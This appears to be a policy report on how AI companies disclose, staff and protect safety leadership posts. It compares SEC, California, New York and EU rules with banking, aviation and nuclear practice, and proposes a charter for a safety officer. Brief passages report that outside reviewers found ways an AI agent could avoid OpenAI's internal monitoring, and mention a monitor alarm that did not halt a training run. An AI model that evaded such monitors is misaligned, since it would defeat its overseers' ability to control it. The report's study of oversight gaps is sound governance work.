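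Disclosure rules are strictest when a company changes its auditor, the outside firm that checks its accounts. The company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and disclose any serious disagreements over accounting in roughly the previous two years. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. Companies can report many other events in a quarterly or annual report that is about to come out, but they must report a change of auditor on a separate Form 8-K.

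A company pays its auditor to check the accounts on behalf of other people. Managers might be tempted to replace an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts with one who will. A chief executive could do the same with a head of safety who refuses to approve a model.

The comparison is imperfect because auditors and managers argue about published accounting standards, while a dispute over whether a model is too deceptive to release may come down to judgement. Outsiders would find it hard to assess two conflicting letters about such a dispute, but they would at least know it had happened. For most of the exits at OpenAI, they still don't know whether there was a dispute.

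### Cybersecurity disclosure as a model

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and which management positions or committees are responsible for it. Companies must also describe the expertise of the people in those positions, how those people learn about attacks and whether they report to the board, but need not name them.

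A disclosure rule for AI companies could be short. It might require OpenAI to disclose the reporting line from its head of safety systems to the chief executive, and when the safety committee learns of a release. In 2026 outsiders had to piece this together from leaked memos and a correction to a news story.

Annual reports are a poor way to track short tenures, though, because someone who took over preparedness in March and moved in December might never appear in one. Companies can also satisfy this kind of rule with bland paragraphs that barely change from year to year.

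Under a faster SEC rule, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC's definition of material includes "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and information, so it would fit OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face badly, because most of the harm in such a case falls on somebody else.

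### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It must now file Form 8-K reports like any other listed company.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, cover risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Her headline also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk.

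Safety leaders are much less prominent than founders. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the powers of the seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not mention an executive in charge of safety.

Investors have a reason to watch for a founder's departure from Anthropic. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders would largely run the company until enough of them had left, when control would pass to the Trust. Jared Kaplan, who took over as responsible scaling officer in 2024, is one of the seven founders. Even shareholders with no interest in safety would want to know if he left, because of the effect on voting control. Most heads of safety are not founders, so their exits would not get this attention.

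Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work, Nolan reported. It warned that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. If so, the few people who can tell whether a model's safety research is sound will be harder to replace, and investors will have more reason to ask questions when one of them leaves.

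An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look in the filing for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. A vacant safety post would fit under governance, and Anthropic has time to add such disclosures before its shares go on sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added new text on AI safety in an amendment.

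But a prospectus is for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second one covering the risks to everyone else. The main difficulty with using securities law for safety is that a resignation can matter to people who own no shares even if it barely affects the share price.

### The status of OpenAI's filing

OpenAI has confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork for an IPO, ABC News reported on 8 June in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have made any of the filing public.

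Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft in a short notice on 1 June and said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The public waited almost five months for the prospectus.

A company must publish its filing and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar all left OpenAI after its June submission, so if any draft described the company's safety leadership, outsiders will be able to compare it with later versions and see what changed.

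The prospectus also has to identify OpenAI's executive officers. Another SEC rule requires companies new to public reporting to identify other employees, such as research scientists, who are expected to make significant contributions to the business. OpenAI could reasonably name its head of safety under this rule, but it decides whose contribution is significant.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

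The framework must also describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure all this happens. SB 53 does not require the company to name a responsible person or to report that one has left.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. When Dylan Scandinaro stopped being OpenAI's head of preparedness in the summer, the company did not have to publish anything because it had not changed its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework could still list the title while the post was empty.

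A vacancy can put a company in breach of its own safety framework if the framework assigns specific duties to the post. Suppose the framework promises that the head of preparedness will sign every capability report. If the post is vacant and nobody signs, the company is breaking its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The law therefore binds companies most tightly when they make specific commitments, which gives cautious companies a good reason to keep their promises vague.

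Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The office may not find out from these reports that the person responsible for a dangerous model has left.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a section on governance. It also provides for the company to publish regular risk reports in addition to the framework itself, with rules on outside review and on what the company may redact. A company could easily use such reports to record who holds each safety post and since when.

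### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York came closer to requiring companies to name who is accountable for safety. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with its safety protocol. It would not have required the developer to announce when those people left.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach and requires developers to describe their governance practices instead. It also sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Companies could sensibly notify that office when a safety leader's post falls vacant, but the law does not require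 them to.

A federal law could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have overturned SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If both were overturned, the laws would no longer require companies to describe their governance, and whistleblowers in California would lose their new protection.

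### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, but this person is a legal contact who need not have any role in safety.

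The details about responsibility are in a code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter agree to allocate four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, for example through a board committee;
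- owning the risks, which can fall to executives such as a head of research;
- supporting and monitoring the company's handling of them;
- giving the board assurance that the system works, for example through internal audit.

At least one top executive must hold the third responsibility, and that executive must not also be in charge of research or product development. Glaese runs both research and safety, so giving her this responsibility would be hard to reconcile with the code. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, but has not made clear publicly who holds it.

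Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a framework describing how they allocate responsibility, along with later updates. They have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to deal with the risks. A company can also assign a responsibility to a position without naming the person who holds it, in which case the framework would not change when that person is replaced. Of the three laws, the EU's does the most to ensure that somebody is responsible, but it requires companies to disclose far more to regulators than to the public.

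### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had for years asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

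Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but an employee with a few days to decide would still have faced the provision.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause containing that promise from its standard exit papers. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It told the people who had signed them that they were free to disclose that they had done so and to raise safety concerns.

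In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Do not use contracts to stop people criticising the company over risks.
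2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the hardest. A company can hardly let each employee decide when its channels have failed, because a mistaken employee might publish instructions that help an attacker. But if the company alone decides, it has no reason to admit failure.

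### What a leaver may say now

A head of safety who resigns today can generally give an opinion, such as that the company is moving too fast, unless they have signed an agreement not to. Jan Leike and David Robinson both gave such opinions about OpenAI. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon accused the company of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" while it prepared for an IPO. Anthropic defended its testing and scaling policy in response, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

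A departing safety leader takes a greater legal risk by disclosing confidential facts than by stating opinions. If they revealed that an unreleased model had failed a safety test on biological weapons in March, for example, the company could sue for breach of confidence. This partly explains why public resignation letters contain far more about company culture than about particular models.

A departing safety leader is safer telling the authorities than speaking publicly. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The SEC also doesn't allow companies, including private ones, to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. OpenAI said its policy protected employees'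 rights to make such disclosures.

California's SB 53 protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

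These protections have three large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who happens to find a problem has to rely on weaker general law. They do not expressly mention former employees, and they do not cover disclosures to the press. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 might be able to rely on SB 53 if they had reported a catastrophic danger internally before their dismissal, but it would not cover the public letter they wrote afterwards.

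Former staff are better protected outside California, where most of the safety leaders in question work. New York's general whistleblower law covers former staff, and so does the EU's whistleblower directive, which also protects some disclosures to the public.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover former employees and contractors, and protect reports about security weaknesses and serious dangers from AI as well as breaches of the law. Companies could not use employment contracts to make people give up these rights.

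### Chloé Bakalar's exit under each rule

Bakalar left OpenAI at the end of July 2026, and the public learned of it from the Financial Times on 10 August. The table shows what each rule would have added. Two of the rules are hypothetical and would extend the existing rules on auditors and cybersecurity to senior AI posts.

| Rule | Would it have covered her exit? | What the public would have learned |
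|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, if OpenAI had been listed | Only if she was one of its best-paid executive officers | Probably nothing |
| Auditor rule, extended to safety and ethics posts | Yes | Whether she resigned, any serious disagreement, and her response |
| Cybersecurity rule, extended to AI | Only in the next annual report | Who was responsible for ethics by then |
| SB 53 | Probably not, as her work was not mainly about catastrophic risk | Nothing |
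| RAISE Act | No, since it had not taken effect | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only if she held a responsibility for systemic risk | Probably nothing, though the AI Office might have heard |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Probably not, for the same reason | Nothing, unless she chose to speak |

No existing rule would have made her departure public. Even if the AI laws had required companies to report vacancies, they would not have covered hers, because they deal with mass casualties and enormous damage. No public evidence shows what she signed when she left, so her silence could mean that she had no complaint, promised not to make one, or prefers privacy.

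A faster rule would have made her departure public only slightly sooner. If her last day was Friday 31 July, a deadline of four business days would have fallen on 6 August, four days before the newspaper's report. The main benefit would have been a dependable record, because OpenAI would have had to confirm the departure itself. If the rule had also required OpenAI to disclose who had taken over her duties, the company would have had to name someone or admit that no one had.

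### Privacy and false alarms

People leave jobs because of illness, divorce or a sick parent, and the public has no right to know these reasons. A company that had to explain every exit would either invade its staff's privacy or give a meaningless explanation such as "new opportunities". The rule for ordinary officers avoids this problem by requiring the company to disclose only the departure and its date. A safety rule could do the same and leave it to the departing person to describe any disagreement.

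The other worry is that reports of routine moves would cause needless alarm. A quiet exit is weak evidence of trouble, yet journalists might treat every notice as a crisis. Shortly before an IPO, a frightening headline could cost a company billions of dollars, so it might keep an unsuitable head of safety in the job to avoid one. But secrecy has not prevented alarming headlines about OpenAI. After the story came out, the company had to deny that it had disbanded its preparedness team. A routine notice in July naming the people who had taken over would probably have caused less alarm. If every developer filed such notices, readers would also get used to harmless ones.

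A rule tied to job titles would be easy to avoid, since a company could abolish the title or never create it. It would be harder to avoid a rule that covered duties listed in the company's safety framework, whatever the title of the person who performs them. Publicly identifying that person could also put off good candidates. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds' head of security personally over what the company had told investors. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but the lawsuit may still worry other security chiefs.

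Privacy and the risk of alarm are good reasons not to make companies publish why a safety leader left, but weak reasons to let them withhold the date of the departure and the name of whoever is now responsible. Regulators in aviation and finance already expect to be told when certain safety and risk posts change hands, even though the same privacy concerns apply there.

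## How could a safety post be made to outlast its holder?

Regulators of banks, investment funds, airlines and data protection already have rules that keep certain safety and risk posts filled and protect the people in them. An AI company could adopt most of these rules in about a page, without a new law. The rules would have required OpenAI to say who took over when people left in 2026, though they would not have stopped anyone from leaving.

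### Handover and temporary cover in British finance

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to punish bank executives because committees had made many of the worst decisions and no individual would admit responsibility for them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. The regime puts a named person on record as answerable for a particular risk.

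The Financial Services and Markets Act and the regulators' rulebooks set out how this works for a post such as chief risk officer:

- Nobody can take up the post permanently until a regulator has approved them.
- The firm gives the regulator a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.
- The firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new holder the information they need to do the job. The Financial Conduct Authority expects this to include unresolved breaches of the rules and any concerns that a regulator has raised.
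- If the holder leaves unexpectedly, somebody without approval can fill in for up to 12 weeks.

If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager for not taking the steps a reasonable person in the job would have taken.

The regime prevents a post from staying vacant indefinitely and a new holder from starting without a handover. OpenAI had no announced head of preparedness from spring 2025 until February 2026. A British bank in that position would have had to put forward a candidate, or give the duties to another approved manager, by about summer 2025.

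In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own supervisor and the survey did not measure whether they took fewer bad risks. Fines have been rare. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system in 2018 that locked customers out of their accounts.

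The 12-week limit proved too tight. In July 2025 the regulators proposed letting a stand-in continue while they considered an application, as long as the firm had submitted it within the 12 weeks. An AI company looking for someone who can judge a test for deception would probably need the same flexibility.

### Protection from dismissal

An American rule is meant to stop fund managers from firing the compliance officer who is investigating them. In 2003 investigators found that several companies managing mutual funds had let favoured clients trade at the expense of ordinary investors. That December the SEC adopted Rule 38a-1, which requires every fund to have a chief compliance officer. Only the fund's board can remove the officer, and a majority of the directors who are independent of the management company must approve the removal.

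The same directors approve the officer's pay and meet the officer at least once a year without managers in the room. The rule also forbids anyone at the fund or its management company to coerce or mislead the officer.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the removal rule made funds behave better. The nearest evidence comes from SEC examiners, who reported in 2020 on compliance officers at investment advisers, where no such rule applies. The examiners found two problems that protection from dismissal would not have fixed: some officers had so many other jobs that they had little time for compliance, and some firms kept important information from them.

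The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects data protection officers, who check how an organisation handles personal information. Under Article 38, an employer may not dismiss or penalise an officer for doing the job, or give instructions on how to do it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer can still dismiss an officer for other reasons, such as incompetence, so a dispute will often be about the real reason for the dismissal.

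Reorganisations are the hardest case. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was outsourcing the work as part of a restructuring. German law is stricter than the EU regulation and allows such a dismissal only for a serious cause. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that countries may provide this extra protection as long as it does not undermine the regulation's aims. Several of OpenAI's safety posts ended in a reorganisation, so the company could easily have satisfied the weaker EU rule by saying that it was changing its structure and was not punishing anybody.

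Twenty-five European data protection authorities sent questionnaires about data protection officers in 2023 and received 17,490 replies. Most replies were encouraging about the officers' skills and duties, the European Data Protection Board reported in January 2024. But the board also found that some officers had too few resources, some had other work that conflicted with the role, and some did not report to top management as the law required.

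### Reporting a vacancy

Federal regulations require large US airlines to have a full-time director of safety. Each airline must list the director's name, duties and authority in its manual, and tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days if the person changes or the post falls vacant. The rule prevents an airline from leaving the post empty without the FAA knowing, but the airline does not have to tell the public.

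A separate regulation requires each airline to name an "accountable executive", who controls its money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. If the director of safety leaves, inspectors can therefore still contact the person responsible.

There is no good way to isolate the effect of the vacancy rule. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed dozens of people, but the FAA also regulates pilots' rest, engine maintenance and almost everything else about a flight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Southwest Airlines had been flying used aircraft bought abroad without confirming that they met American standards. Southwest was required to have a director of safety the whole time, and the FAA had known about the problem but let the planes keep flying.

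### Access to the board

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires American banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer with experience of large, complex firms. The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the officer's pay must not discourage an honest assessment of the bank's risks. The double reporting line is meant to stop a chief executive from filtering bad news before the directors hear it.

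Banks with this kind of reporting line did better in the 2008 crisis, although cautious boards may explain both the reporting line and the better results. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is a more detailed example of what happens when the required post is empty.

### Eight months without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. In February 2022 its chief executive told supervisors that he intended to replace the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta. She stepped down on 29 April and moved into what looked like a mostly advisory role that included helping to find her successor, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that she left the company in October and that Kim Olson took over in December. The bank therefore had no chief risk officer for between seven and eight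 months. It failed on 10 March 2023.

The bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve knew about the vacancy from the start. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the failure, says they could have cited the bank for breaking Regulation YY. They consulted staff at the Federal Reserve Board and decided not to, because the bank was searching for someone suitable. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. Many of them were new and, in the supervisors' words that August, "still completing baseline assessments".

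Investors found out much later, when the bank gave the details in a proxy statement, a document for shareholders ahead of their annual meeting. The bank filed it on 3 March 2023, one week before the collapse.

The vacancy probably explains only a small part of the failure. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and relied on large uninsured deposits. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In April 2020, two years before Izurieta stepped down, supervisors had described its risk department as immature and short of authority. In 2022, both the supervisors and the bank concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size, so keeping her might not have helped.

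The directors were a bigger problem. One of them told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An examination that started before the vacancy found that the board's oversight, the risk programme and internal audit were all inadequate. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator gave the board these results in a letter dated 31 May 2022, which became public the next year.

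The first of the four main findings the Federal Reserve (2023) announced from its review was that the bank failed to manage its risks. The vacancy was not among the four. The full review calls a chief risk officer "one layer of important internal oversight", but makes clear that the business and finance departments had to manage the risks themselves. An experienced officer who arrived in May 2022 might still have persuaded the bank to raise money while it could, but Olson started little more than two months before the bank failed.

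The 2023 review is limited because the Federal Reserve was investigating itself. It also relied on hindsight and had to be finished in less than seven weeks, according to its *Preface* (2023). In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented early findings from an outside review by the consultants Starling, who concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, a month before the vacancy began. Examiners had felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and it was unclear who had the authority to act, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*.

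*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes these early findings as an assessment of three previous government reviews. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history. But the description of cautious examiners fits how supervisors handled the missing risk officer, since they knew about a clear breach and found a sensible reason to wait.

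Telling a regulator about a vacancy may achieve little if the regulator then has to decide whether to act. Some consequence should follow automatically when the post has been empty for too long.

### Running an AI company like a nuclear plant

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he proposed borrowing from industries where learning through accidents is too dangerous. He wanted backup safeguards and more careful planning so that an ordinary human mistake could not "open a door to disaster", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

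The most detailed account of his essay is 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article whose title casts him as a veteran of 12 launches resigning in protest. It says he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He made two recommendations:

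1. AI companies should make much more use of what aviation and nuclear power already know about safety.
2. Before they build markedly more capable systems, they should develop the science to make sure that a model chooses safely when nobody is watching.

His example of a missing safeguard is a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. In a system with proper backups, the run would have stopped automatically unless someone quickly confirmed that the alarm was false.

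American nuclear regulations show what this approach could mean for a safety post. A person with a senior operator's licence must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running. Without one, the plant has to shut down, so it cannot run for eight months while it looks for a senior operator. Staff who check the quality of safety equipment must have enough independence from cost and schedule to do their work properly.

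The comparison is limited because a reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades and regulators know a lot about how it can fail, whereas OpenAI releases new models every few months. Nobody could yet write a reliable licensing exam for the person who approves those models. Robinson concedes this in the second recommendation, which calls for science that does not exist.

Robinson had drafted OpenAI's safety rules, so Robinson's complaint about the company's culture is a serious warning against expecting too much from another document. But staffing rules can help change a culture, because people who are always rushing to the next launch will not stop to fill a vacancy unless the launch depends on it.

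### Audit, pay and outside review

The internal auditors Schuett proposes would help, because they could check whether each safety post had a holder, whether that person received a proper handover and whether anybody acted on it. The people running the company are unlikely to make these checks well while they are reorganising it.

Deferred pay, which an executive earns now but receives years later, could discourage decisions that look good only until the next launch. British banks must defer part of senior managers' bonuses and can reduce them if serious problems emerge, though regulators shortened the deferral period in 2025. Microsoft began linking part of its top executives' pay to security in 2024, after serious breaches of its systems. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus that year and received about half the cash the usual formula would have given him.

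If a head of safety loses money whenever OpenAI reports an incident, they have a reason not to call something an incident. A better rule would withhold deferred pay only from people who hid a known danger or ignored a required test, and would still pay those who resign after an honest disagreement. Otherwise, a head of safety with $2 million in unpaid bonuses would have to think hard about whether they could afford to leave. Part of the chief executive's bonus could depend on keeping the safety posts filled.

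Outside reviewers remain when a company's head of safety resigns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published two outside reviews in the autumn of 2026. One of them, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, covers the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers tested the system for three weeks and found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

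News of Johannes Heidecke's departure had come out only 11 days earlier. There is no evidence that his exit caused the gaps, which may have existed for months, but a list of them would have helped a new head of safety a great deal in the first week.

The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and said it understated the acceleration.

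METR was evidently willing to contradict the company that gave it access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable for research methods, but it leaves readers having to trust METR on the most important part of the argument. Anthropic could give the unredacted version to its directors and a regulator, and have METR say publicly whether the redacted material would change a reader's conclusions.

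METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Unless the company has promised to let reviewers return, outside reviews can end without an announcement, just as a safety post can.

### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on which practices companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should adopt. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. On average, about 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices listed. The most popular practices, which included testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models, each had 98% agreement.

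Most respondents also agreed that these companies should have a chief risk officer. Support for this was weaker than for testing and outside audits.

The survey shows that a chief risk officer was a mainstream idea among people who worked on the subject, including employees of the companies concerned. Those employees supported the survey's 50 proposals as a whole more than respondents from universities and civil society did. This is not evidence that the post works. The sample was small, the researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could agree with every proposal without committing to carry any of them out. They also did not have to decide what the officer could stop or what should happen when the officer left.

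### A one-page charter

The charter below combines the rules from other industries. "The committee" means the board committee responsible for safety, which at OpenAI would be the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

1. **Duties.** The safety officer signs, or refuses to sign, the risk assessment of every model that may reach a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. If the officer refuses, the chief executive can overrule the refusal only in writing, and must send the reasons to the committee before release.
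2. **Appointment.** The chief executive proposes a candidate and the committee appoints. The company publishes the officer's name and duties.
3. **Removal.** Only the committee can dismiss the officer, move them to another job, reduce their duties or pay, or change their reporting line. It hears from the officer first and records its reasons.
4. **Board access.** The officer meets the committee every quarter without other executives, and can contact its chair at any time.
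5. **Budget.** The committee approves a yearly budget for staff and computing power. Management cannot cut it during the year without the committee's consent.
6. **Deputy.** A deputy, whom the committee has approved in advance, takes over on the day the officer leaves. The deputy can serve for 12 weeks, and the committee can extend this once by another 12.
7. **Handover.** The officer keeps a list of open risks, unfinished tests, promised repairs and overruled objections. The successor and the committee receive an updated copy within two weeks of a departure. If the officer cannot update it, the deputy does.
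8. **Notice.** Within 10 days of any change or vacancy, the company publishes the date and the name of the person who now holds each duty. It does not have to give a reason.
9. **Empty post.** When the deputy's time runs out and the committee has appointed nobody, the company releases no model that needs the officer's signature.
10. **Changes.** The committee reviews the charter every year. Only the committee can change it, and the company publishes the new version before it takes effect.

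The third clause follows the American fund rule but also covers reassignment, because all three of OpenAI's announced heads of preparedness moved to other work. The tenth clause stops the chief executive from getting around the other clauses by rewriting them.

The ninth clause is the most important. It adapts a rule from nuclear control rooms, and it would have forced a decision at Silicon Valley Bank, where everyone had a good reason to wait a little longer. Because the clause blocks a release until the company has a head of safety, a company in a hurry to launch might propose someone weak, so the committee makes the appointment.

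The budget clause covers promises like the computing power OpenAI pledged to its superalignment team. With such a clause, the team's leaders could have reported any shortfall to the committee while they still worked at OpenAI.

The charter does not give the safety officer a veto. OpenAI's committee can already halt a model, and it needs to hear about a disagreement in time to use that power. A company without such a committee should think about a veto more seriously.

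A charter that exists only as internal policy is easy to ignore. OpenAI could put the charter in its published safety framework, which California law requires it to follow, or in the contract that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority over the company.

### The charter applied to OpenAI in 2026

If this charter had covered OpenAI's head of safety systems and head of preparedness from 1 February 2026, the first would have signed for alignment and safeguards, and the second for dangerous capabilities. The table applies the charter to the company's main changes between then and August.

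| Event | What would have changed | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February: Sam Altman announces Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness | The SSC would have made the appointment | The post had already been without an announced holder since spring 2025 |
| 11 February: OpenAI disbands mission alignment and Joshua Achiam becomes chief futurist | Nothing, because the charter does not cover his post | OpenAI could still have moved him |
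| 27 June to 7 July: warning signs appear before the attack on Hugging Face | Heidecke or Scandinaro could have called the SSC's chair directly | Staff could still have judged the signs harmless and told neither of them |
| July: Heidecke leaves and Mia Glaese takes charge of both research and safety | The SSC would have had to approve the new reporting line, and Saachi Jain would have received a list of open problems | Heidecke could still have left, and the SSC could have approved the merger |
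| 24 July: Achiam resigns | Nothing | OpenAI could still have left the futurist's post empty |
| End of July: Chloé Bakalar leaves | Nothing, unless OpenAI extended the charter to ethics | She could still have left without giving a reason |
| July or August: Scandinaro moves and OpenAI divides the work on preparedness | The SSC would have had to agree, and OpenAI would have published who held each duty | The SSC could have agreed that several leaders were better than one |
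| 7 August: OpenAI slows work on Astra | Nothing yet, but the release in September would have needed a signature | OpenAI would still have had to judge how dangerous Astra was |

The charter would have made the most difference to preparedness. A notice naming the people who now handled cyber, biological and self-improvement risks would have made clear who had the job, whatever had happened to the team. If OpenAI had abolished the post without the SSC's consent, it could not have released Astra once the deputy's allotted time ended.

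Under the charter, the handover in safety systems would also have been better documented. Heidecke's exit became public at a particularly bad time for a change of leadership, on 10 July, three days after OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Jain already knew the company and may have needed little help, but the charter would not have relied on that. If her interim term had started on 10 July, OpenAI would have had until 2 October to make her appointment permanent or ask for an extension.

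The SSC would probably have approved the merger of safety and research. Mark Chen had a plausible argument for it, and part-time directors rarely reject a chief executive's plan for organising the company. But they would have had to consider who could refuse a launch once the head of safety reported to a research executive, and they might have asked, as a condition of approval, that the head of safety also report separately to the board.

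Bakalar's case shows why it matters which posts a company includes. If the charter had covered ethics, OpenAI would have had 10 days from her exit to say who, if anyone, had taken over her duties.

### Objections to a protected post

A company can ignore a safety officer it cannot fire. European data protection officers have strong legal protection, but some still lack time or access to top management. Colleagues could leave a safety officer off an email list, or deliver a 400-page test report the night before a launch.

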